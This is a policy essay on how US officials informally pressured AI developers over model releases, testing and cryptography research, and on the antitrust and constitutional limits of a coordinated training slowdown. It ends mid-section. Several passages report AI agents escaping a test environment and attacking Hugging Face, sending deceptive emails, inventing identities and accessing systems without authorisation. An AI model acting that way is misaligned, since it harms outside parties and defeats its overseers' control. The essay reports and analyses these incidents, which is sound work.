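Anthropic made one technical change. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) listed four further commitments:

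- to give designated officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they can test them before release;
- to tell the government promptly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic described the commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so it is hard to tell how much officials had demanded. Lutnick said only that the two sides had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). None of the four commitments restricts the training of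 new models.

### The request about GPT-5.6

Anthropic's models were still unavailable when the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. The Information reported that Altman told his staff about the request on Wednesday 24 June. Axios reported that he also discussed the model that day with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Altman sent his memo on Thursday, and The Information published the story within hours.

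The request had therefore been private for at least a day, and probably longer, since someone must have made it before Altman announced it. Telling the staff made a leak almost certain. If a hundred people heard about the request, and each had the 5% chance of disclosing it assumed earlier, the chance of a leak would be more than 99%.

A source told Axios that the government had asked for a limit on GPT-5.6 because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. In OpenAI's own tests, however, the strongest version, Sol, found the beginnings of attacks on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but produced no working one. OpenAI rated Sol below "Critical", the company's highest level of cyber risk.

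The preview began on Friday. OpenAI sent the names of prospective customers to the government, which replied with "feedback", according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI publicly objected that this process kept the best tools from cyber defenders, foreign partners and others, and said it should not become the "long-term default". It said it had agreed because this was the best way to get the model to more people within weeks.

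The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release the model. A White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide for themselves when to release their models. The official cited Trump's executive order of 2 June, which rules out mandatory licensing.

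Altman had told his staff that officials were approving customers one by one. The two accounts are compatible only if OpenAI could have served a customer that officials had rejected. OpenAI had little reason to try, since a general release was probably about two weeks away.

OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). That day Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick and Bessent, but he didn't say what they were (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, 2026). By then the public knew about the request and could see the result, but the terms were still secret.

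### The unpublished framework

In his June order, Trump also told officials to design a voluntary system for testing frontier models. On 4 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met at the White House and agreed to the resulting framework. The administration decided not to publish it, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still unpublished.

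Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who described it to reporters. A developer can give the government a model for review up to 30 days before release, and officials want the model to be nearly ready for launch. The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models are covered, using tests that may be classified.

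Amodei wrote in November that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company with a three-month lead, a full thirty-day review would use up a third of that lead, unless its competitors faced the same delay.

During the review, the model would reportedly stay in a high-security environment, and the company's own employees would have limited access to it. If so, they might have to go up to a month without using it to help build its successor. Of the known arrangements, this comes closest to slowing development, although staff could use the model before submission and continue training other models.

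The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download, including the Chinese models that worry US officials most. A voluntary American review would have had little influence on Chinese developers anyway. The exemption could help American companies that are trying to catch up with the leaders, but it could also harm them if customers come to prefer models that the government has reviewed.

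Meta agreed to the framework with the others, and none of the requests described here was directed at Meta alone. In the same week, it disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a misconfigured security test. Anthropic and OpenAI had already reported similar incidents, so all three had reason to accept some outside testing.

### British testers

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the purpose was to secure American systems first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quoted another reason: "Because they're American companies."

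Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release. In August it reported that, during its own tests, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as inventing GitHub identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had connected the models to the internet and switched off important safeguards. American officials could reasonably want to know what a new model can do before someone tests it that way, but a delay would give a foreign institute less time to find dangers that American reviewers had missed.

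One of Politico's two sources was a senior administration official, so this time the government that made the request helped to make it public. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions, and it isn't clear whether they complied. The companies had little money at stake, since the institute tests models rather than buying them at scale.

### Research on breaking codes

On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. Any further work would go to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. The NSA had made the request weeks earlier, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The agency and the companies have neither confirmed nor denied the request.

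Faisal wrote that the story rested on unnamed sources in a single newspaper, but Cornelißen (2026) wrote in *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* that the Financial Times had reported the same thing. There is better evidence for the concern behind the reported request. On 2 December, the NSA and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. The Financial Times' sources said the discoveries did not break RSA-2048, a widely used standard that protects websites, email and online banking.

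OpenAI restricted some of this work, but perhaps not because the NSA asked. In mid-November its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solution could break encryption, warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". Cornelißen wrote that OpenAI had separated off its cryptography research before the request. If so, the NSA was partly asking for something the company already wanted.

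On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on a theoretical way for quantum computers to attack new encryption standards designed to withstand them. This suggests that the company refused the request, though it may have finished the research beforehand or agreed on an exception. The Financial Times' sources said that unpublished discoveries, not these papers, had prompted the official warning.

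The NSA apparently named a whole field to avoid in 2026, although in the 1970s it would not tell Martin Hellman which subjects were off limits. Naming a field is easier when the recipients are two companies rather than every university mathematician. The NSA had its own interest in the arrangement, because it breaks foreign codes and would like to hear about weaknesses first. Foreign researchers could also learn from the public warning of 2 December that AI had found something worth looking for, whereas Flerov had to infer from the absence of journal papers that there was something to find.

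### The episodes compared

The table includes the June order for comparison. Where the date of a request has not been published, the count starts from the earliest date the request is known to have existed. Some of the leverage is inferred because officials did not state it explicitly.

| | Who asked | For what | Leverage | Time to disclosure | Response | Time to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
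| Mythos, April | White House | No expansion from about 50 to 120 organisations | Access to government business | Unknown | Disputed one reason; kept talking | Unknown; Fable's release overtook it |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June: **an order** | Commerce Department | No foreign users | Export law | Same day | Withdrew both models | 18 days |
| GPT-5.6, June | Two White House offices | Approved customers only | The example of Anthropic | At least 1 day | Complied under protest | At least 15 days |
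| Framework, August | White House | Up to 30 days' review before release | Future export orders | Same day; text still unpublished in September | Companies agreed | 63 days from the June executive order to agreement |
| British testers, September | White House | No British tests before a US review | Future reviews | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cryptography, autumn | NSA | Pause research; use a small team | The NSA's role in reviews | Weeks | Unclear; OpenAI had restricted some work | Unknown |

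### Did the order against Anthropic persuade OpenAI?

OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 less than two weeks after the Commerce Department forced the best models of its main competitor, Anthropic, off the market. The order made a penalty for refusal more likely in the earlier inequality. Altman could also see that cooperating in testing did not guarantee protection from such an order, because Anthropic had worked with the government for weeks before releasing Fable 5.

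The source who spoke to Axios, however, said that OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models. That weakens the idea that fear explains everything. But letting officials review each customer is a much bigger concession than showing them a new model, and the source did not say that OpenAI had already agreed to customer reviews.

Complying also cost OpenAI fairly little money. Altman expected the limit to last a couple of weeks, and Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable for the first few days of it. OpenAI's general release came eight days after Fable 5 returned, so the company lost less business to Anthropic than it would have in an ordinary month.

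Anthropic's behaviour in April is a rough comparison. No developer had yet received an export order, and the company openly disputed one of the government's reasons. But it was already subject to the Pentagon's label, and the White House was looking for a way around that label, so Anthropic faced a different mix of threats and rewards.

The order probably made OpenAI more willing to comply, but the evidence is essentially one case, in which the company also had good commercial reasons to agree. The companies had another reason to accept the framework in August, since OpenAI had asked in June for a "repeatable process" to replace improvised requests. Responses to the later requests are too uncertain to serve as evidence.

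### What the government left alone

In April, June and September, officials wanted to control who could use a model. The August framework concerned models that were nearly ready for release. In none of these requests did officials ask a company to delay, shorten or shrink a training run.

The NSA's request was an exception to this pattern because it concerned the companies' own research. It limited what staff could do with a model rather than who outside the company could have it. But a company could comply fully and still train a more capable model, which might be better at the mathematics that worried the agency.

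A limit on release suited the government for practical reasons. Officials worried that attackers would get the models, and they could check a list of 20 customers without visiting a data centre. They also wanted to use the models themselves, and an agency that complains about competition for Mythos is unlikely to want Mythos's successor delayed.

When Amodei announced Anthropic's voluntary delay to a training run in November, he also asked Congress to let the government temporarily halt the development of dangerous systems, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

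These cases don't rule out a secret request about training, because outsiders are much less likely to notice a delayed training run than a missing model.

### Flexible control or favouritism

The White House has defended its approach mainly by calling it voluntary. One official told Gold that the administration was working with developers on "shared approaches", and another said companies were free to release what they liked. That claim is hard to reconcile with events in June, when one company had just lost its best product under an order whose reasons the government did not publish.

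A better argument for informal requests is that they are faster. The government acted three days after Fable's release, but needed two months to design even a voluntary framework. Congress has been slower still. In September senators discussed a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, then left for the election recess without advancing it. If a model really did make attacks on hospitals or banks easy, waiting for a law would be a poor choice.

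Secrecy also has a practical justification. Developers can prepare for a published test, and attackers may learn from it which weaknesses the government is worried about. Officials may have learned about a danger from a source they need to protect. But the company has to know enough to fix the problem. The dispute over Fable became easier to resolve once Anthropic, Amazon and the government could examine the same report, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that officials had to withhold the details at first.

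Critics object that informal control is arbitrary. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it an "informal" licensing system without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab described it as backdoor licensing. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thought the August framework would be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden rules that Trump had repealed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter regulation, also criticised the framework, arguing that a rulebook meant to protect the public cannot work if only technology companies know its contents.

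The treatment of GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 shows why companies might worry. OpenAI and the administration considered GPT-5.6 roughly equal to Mythos, and both developers had shown officials their models in advance. Yet OpenAI received a request before release, while Fable 5's developer received an order afterwards. The difference may have an innocent explanation, since the Amazon report reached the government only after Fable 5 was public, but outsiders cannot check this without published criteria.

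Favouritism is hard to prove or disprove for the same reason. In July Altman said reports that OpenAI had offered the government a 5% stake in the company contained "a lot of inaccuracies". Even if the reports were entirely wrong, no public record shows that officials judged the release on security alone. Smaller developers have a more concrete complaint, because officials explained the framework to only a handful of companies, which could then prepare for a review whose terms their competitors had not seen.

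A company that disagrees with an informal decision also has nowhere to appeal. It can protest publicly, as OpenAI did, but the same officials may review its next model. In October Anthropic proposed to California's governor that officials should have to go to court to block a model that poses a serious risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. The senators' bill would instead let the government block a model first, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court.

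The Senate version deals better with the argument from speed, because officials could act within hours and justify their actions later. Judges can also examine classified evidence in private. But judicial review would not have helped OpenAI in June, because a company that agrees to a request has no decision to challenge.

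## Developers' calls for a joint slowdown, and the law

AI developers also asked officials to help them slow down, at a time when officials were asking them to hold back finished models. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). On 29 July Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

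The signatories wanted to be able to arrange a pause later, because "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down on its own. They weren't asking any company to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

Anthropic had already said in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). TechTrenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one rival would always refuse. That may be too cynical, but the condition does suggest that Anthropic would answer a private request by asking what the other developers were doing.

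### Pauses without a known request

Developers did slow some of their training without a joint agreement. In July about 1,200 OpenAI agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped from a test environment. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. In August the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, for models it planned to deploy. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

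Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems, and the company paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Both companies largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models, shortly after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. The Associated Press (2026) reported that training would resume only when the company was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI also delayed the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the September pause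 had come "at a real competitive cost".

No official is publicly known to have requested these pauses. They show that a developer can stop training for a few weeks without waiting for its rivals to do the same, but not that it could stop for many months. A request would probably have the best chance of success just after an incident, when the engineers already have a reason to stop, but it would also achieve less then, because the company might have paused anyway.

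### Agreement in September

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that the attack on Hugging Face suggested a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He worried that such a swarm might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two before models became that capable could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

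Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each company would let independent evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk and Hassabis also supported Amodei's call, but nobody had named an amount of computing power or a date.

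The government was less receptive. Four days earlier, Bessent had said that "we can't pause" because the Chinese wouldn't. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Press accounts of it mention internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no limit on training.

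Even the promise about evaluators has been hard to keep. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi credited the companies with letting evaluators in but wrote that they had not given evaluators the full access of an employee. Such access is difficult and awkward to grant because companies have trade secrets to protect. The promise shrank within eleven weeks even though it was public, and a secret promise could shrink without anyone noticing.

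### A delay, a waiting period and a ceiling

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) described further steps and proposed a law. He denied that a particular incident had caused Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. The transfers are better evidence of commitment than the new pretraining date, because they take staff off their old work and colleagues notice.

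Amodei called six weeks "substantial", given how close together the leading companies are. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, Anthropic would make as much progress in six weeks as it made in twelve weeks in 2025. It lost less than that because its smaller-scale research continued.

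The company's share price rose 15.9% that day, according to the Associated Press. TechTrenches pointed out that index funds had to buy the stock at the day's close, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. Still, Anthropic evidently felt able to announce the delay eleven days after going public. A company that has publicly called for slowing down risks little embarrassment by doing so, and needs secrecy much less than Khrushchev did in 1962.

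The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build the next one works differently from a training cap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next model requires 180 days of research at the pace staff can manage with the old model. If the new model makes research s times faster but they can use it only after w days, the work takes

w + (180 − w) ÷ s days.

| Waiting period | New model doubles the pace | New model multiplies the pace by ten |
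|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 18 days |
| 14 days | 97 days | 31 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 99 days |

The waiting period's effect grows from small to large as AI does more of the research. In the right-hand column, a 60-day wait quadruples the time between models. Anthropic's 14-day trial would lengthen it much less. During the wait, a company could still use the old model to help train larger ones, so anyone requesting limits mainly because of the size of training runs would need a different measure.

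OpenAI's co-founders proposed evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to prove their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one. The co-founders suggested perplexity as the main measure. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. If it gave two correct words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better predictions. Developers can measure perplexity during training, so they could in principle stop a run at an agreed level.

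According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures on internal code, which outsiders cannot check. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman didn't name a first threshold, a verifier or a penalty.

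The two companies disagree about who should decide. OpenAI wants standards that the developers share, while Amodei wants a law under which the authorities could block training. A secret request fits neither proposal well. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June, had also said that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI, rather than "any one lab, company, or special interest group".

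An official might still find allies inside the companies. According to an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and some want to stop training new ones. They might welcome a request, but they would also have a reason to make it public.

### The sceptics

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed cost of tests and audits, while businesses with many small custom models cannot. *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), an opinion column in The Blaze, made a similar objection. It added that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, over dangers that now look exaggerated.

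Mynavi News reported that Amodei's proposed rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. This answers Sacks's objection for small custom models, but not for a challenger that is catching up, because the rules would start applying to it just as it became a serious competitor.

Others doubt that the companies are slowing at all. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and two more models on 9 November. But in October it told investors in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month. TechTrenches, which noted both the releases and the reported delay, believed that something had really changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The releases are also consistent with a delay, since a training run that starts late affects products months later.

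Nathan Calvin's list, which thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, is harder to answer. Anthropic has made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, and its current safety policy dropped earlier commitments to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. After the White House accord, it said that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices, including the delayed release of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Those sacrifices were real, but a company with that many chips to pay for would find a long pause very expensive, and one that thinks safety requires being in the lead would be reluctant to grant a request that its rivals had not received.

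Some critics find the proposals too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed a ban on superintelligent AI. Federal legislation has largely stalled. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) thought that could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but Trump could still veto a bill.

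### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most of these agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons. Agreements between competitors to limit output are usually illegal per se, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as such an agreement.

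Safety might not be an acceptable justification even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about catastrophic risks, but doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years litigating the question.

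A company that slows down by itself is safe, because it has agreed with nobody. The risk therefore depends on how a pause comes about. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Felstead's analysis suggests these levels of risk:

| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
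|---|---|
| Each developer decides, under public pressure | Low |
| Developers agree with one another | High; possibly illegal per se |
| Each developer contracts with the same auditor | Lower, but one company's failed test still stops its rivals |
| A statute requires it | Largely disappears |

Commitments, notifications and checks make a joint pause reliable, but they also help a plaintiff to prove that the companies had an agreement.

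On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that the companies agreed to slow down, mostly on 12 September, and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions. They object to competitors deciding "among themselves that competition is too dangerous". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), they accept that a company may slow down alone and that companies may ask the government for rules or an exemption. There seems to have been no ruling by early December.

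The suit's obvious weakness is its evidence of an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an actual agreement, since competitors often do similar things independently. Three of Amodei's rivals publicly praised an essay, but that is thin evidence, and the only specific promise Altman made that day was to admit evaluators. The subscribers must also show harm, and the releases that sceptics cite against Anthropic would help the company's defence on that point.

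A private request could create better evidence of an agreement. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients and asked each to impose the same restrictions on other cinemas. The Supreme Court held that the distributors could be conspirators without having spoken to one another, because each had joined a plan knowing that it depended on the others. An official who asks five developers to pause, and assures each that the others have agreed, would be following a similar pattern. Each developer would also need that assurance before it could safely pause.

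### What officials can promise

The developers asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Amodei's essay had suggested only a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman wrote that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) had already reported that developers feared antitrust scrutiny if they worked together.

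Antitrust officials were mostly unconvinced. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. The remarks appear in a legal commentary on Mondaq. The commentary distinguishes agreeing on the pace of development from sharing information about attacks, which the agencies have long tolerated.

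The Justice Department can tell a company in a "business review" letter whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, but the letter doesn't stop state attorneys general or customers from suing. Customers who win receive three times their losses. In a hypothetical case where a six-month slowdown reduced the value of 20 million subscriptions by $1 a month, the loss would be $120 million and the damages $360 million. Any one of the companies could have to pay the full amount.

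An official's private encouragement protects companies even less. In the 1930s major oil companies bought surplus gasoline from independent refiners in the Midwest to keep prices up. When the government prosecuted them, they argued that federal officials had known about and approved the purchases. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940) the Supreme Court held that this was no defence, even if officials had "winked at them or tacitly approved them". A 1933 law had allowed immunity for plans with formal government approval, which the companies had never obtained.

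A cabinet secretary who privately encouraged several developers to agree on a pause would leave them in the same position. Even if the secretary sincerely promised that the government would not sue, customers would still have four years to do so, and the next administration might take a different view. The promise would also be hard to prove if both sides had kept it deniable. A developer that slowed down alone at an official's request, without relying on what its rivals did, would have no agreement with a competitor to defend.

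Congress has provided a formal route for some cases. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets companies make voluntary agreements that help to provide for the national defence, and gives them a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones, for what they do under those agreements. The government has used it to arrange shipping for the military and, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the supply of medical equipment. The main steps are:

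1. The president, or an official acting for him, finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence.
2. The government announces meetings in the Federal Register, its official gazette. A federal official chairs them, antitrust officials can attend, and someone keeps a full transcript.
3. The attorney general finds that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose, and publishes the finding.
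4. The agreement takes effect for up to five years, under government supervision.

The companies have to follow the procedure and stay within the agreement. Officials can close some meetings and withhold classified material, so they could keep parts of a slowdown secret, but not its existence. The section also might not cover a slowdown. The government has mostly used it to increase supply, and a court might hesitate to extend it to an agreement to produce less. The case for coverage would be stronger if officials could show that a particular training run threatened national security.

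A statute requiring all frontier developers to stop at a defined threshold would avoid the problem, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its competitors. Felstead thinks this is the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

### When a request becomes coercion

Officials who approach one developer face fewer antitrust problems, but they may be tempted to press it too hard. The Supreme Court first dealt with such pressure in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent a book distributor notices that listed titles it considered unsuitable for young people and said it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited the distributor to ask what he had done about the notices. The commission couldn't ban books, and the distributor was in theory free to ignore it, but he stopped selling the titles. The Court held that the commission's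 conduct was unconstitutional censorship, since people don't lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats" from officials.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association accused Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, of threatening its insurers. It alleged that she had privately told executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the case to continue. It held that officials may criticise and try to persuade, but may not use their power to make one private party punish another's speech. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, judges consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has authority over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. But in 2025 an appeals court held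 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

An official who has authority over a company's exports or contracts can therefore coerce it without issuing an order. After the June order against Anthropic, a developer could reasonably read a polite request as a threat. But an official's power over a company would not by itself make a request coercive, because almost every federal official who might ask for restraint has some.

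*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) makes such pressure difficult for outsiders to challenge. Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing to sue because they had not shown that government pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals or was likely to cause more. The platforms had removed similar posts before most of their contacts with the officials. The Court didn't decide whether the officials had coerced anyone.

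A customer or researcher who objected to a training delay would have the same difficulty. OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused training for their own stated reasons, so either could plausibly explain another pause without mentioning an official. Secrecy would make the cause even harder to prove. The developer could more easily show that it was harmed, but it would have to sue people who may review its next model.

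All three cases concern speech, and training a model may not count as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over encryption exports, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning is harder to apply to model weights, which people don't read to learn their author's ideas. A judge might treat a cap on computing power much like a limit on factory machinery. A developer would have a stronger First Amendment claim if the official wanted to keep certain opinions out of a model's output, or was punishing the company for its public criticism. Otherwise the developer would have to argue that the official had exceeded his legal powers, and courts normally consider that argument only after an agency has made a final decision. A deniable phone call asking for a smaller training run is unlikely to count as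 a final decision.

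## What a private request to cap training would need

No private request for a developer to delay a training run is publicly known, so this case is hypothetical. Someone privately asks a frontier developer to hold its next large training run for 90 days. The developer had planned to start the run next month. During the hold, it can keep selling its existing models, training smaller ones and doing research.

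### The price of 90 days

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one capabilities index. In September 2026 it put growth in the best score at about 14 points a year, and the two leading developers at 167 and 165. Ninety days of growth is

14 × 90 ÷ 365 ≈ 3.5 points

which is more than the gap between them. If the leader lost all of that, it would go from 2 points ahead to 1.5 behind. If the follower did, it would end up 5.5 points behind, or about 140 days. At this pace a 2-point gap is worth 52 days. Anthropic's six-week delay fits inside that, but 90 days does not.

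The arithmetic is rough. Epoch scores released models, and a company may have a better one it hasn't released. TechTrenches cites a post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, probably giving up much of a lead of several months. Four months of progress is almost 5 points, so a developer that trails on published scores could be ahead internally. The 14 points are also an average, and actual scores jump when a new model comes out.

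A held run need not cost the full 90 days either, because researchers keep finding ways to train the same model with less computation. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose the run would have taken 100 days, and researchers can apply everything they learn during the hold:

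| Yearly fall in computation needed | Length of the run after the hold | Actual delay | Cost in index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 days | 90 days | 3.5 |
| 3-fold | 76 days | 66 days | 2.5 |
| 60-fold | 36 days | 26 days | 1.0 |

The leader still loses its lead under the slower estimate but keeps half of it under the faster one. But if the next model was going to speed up the company's research, holding that model back could delay the company by more than 90 days.

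The financial cost is easier to bear. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months. If a hold eventually cost a company of that size one quarter's growth, it would lose about $5 billion of revenue in a quarter. Anthropic had $131 billion in hand. It had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power, more than the $500 billion on Nathan Calvin's list. It would have to keep paying for chips during a hold, but it could use them to serve customers.

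### Four possible askers

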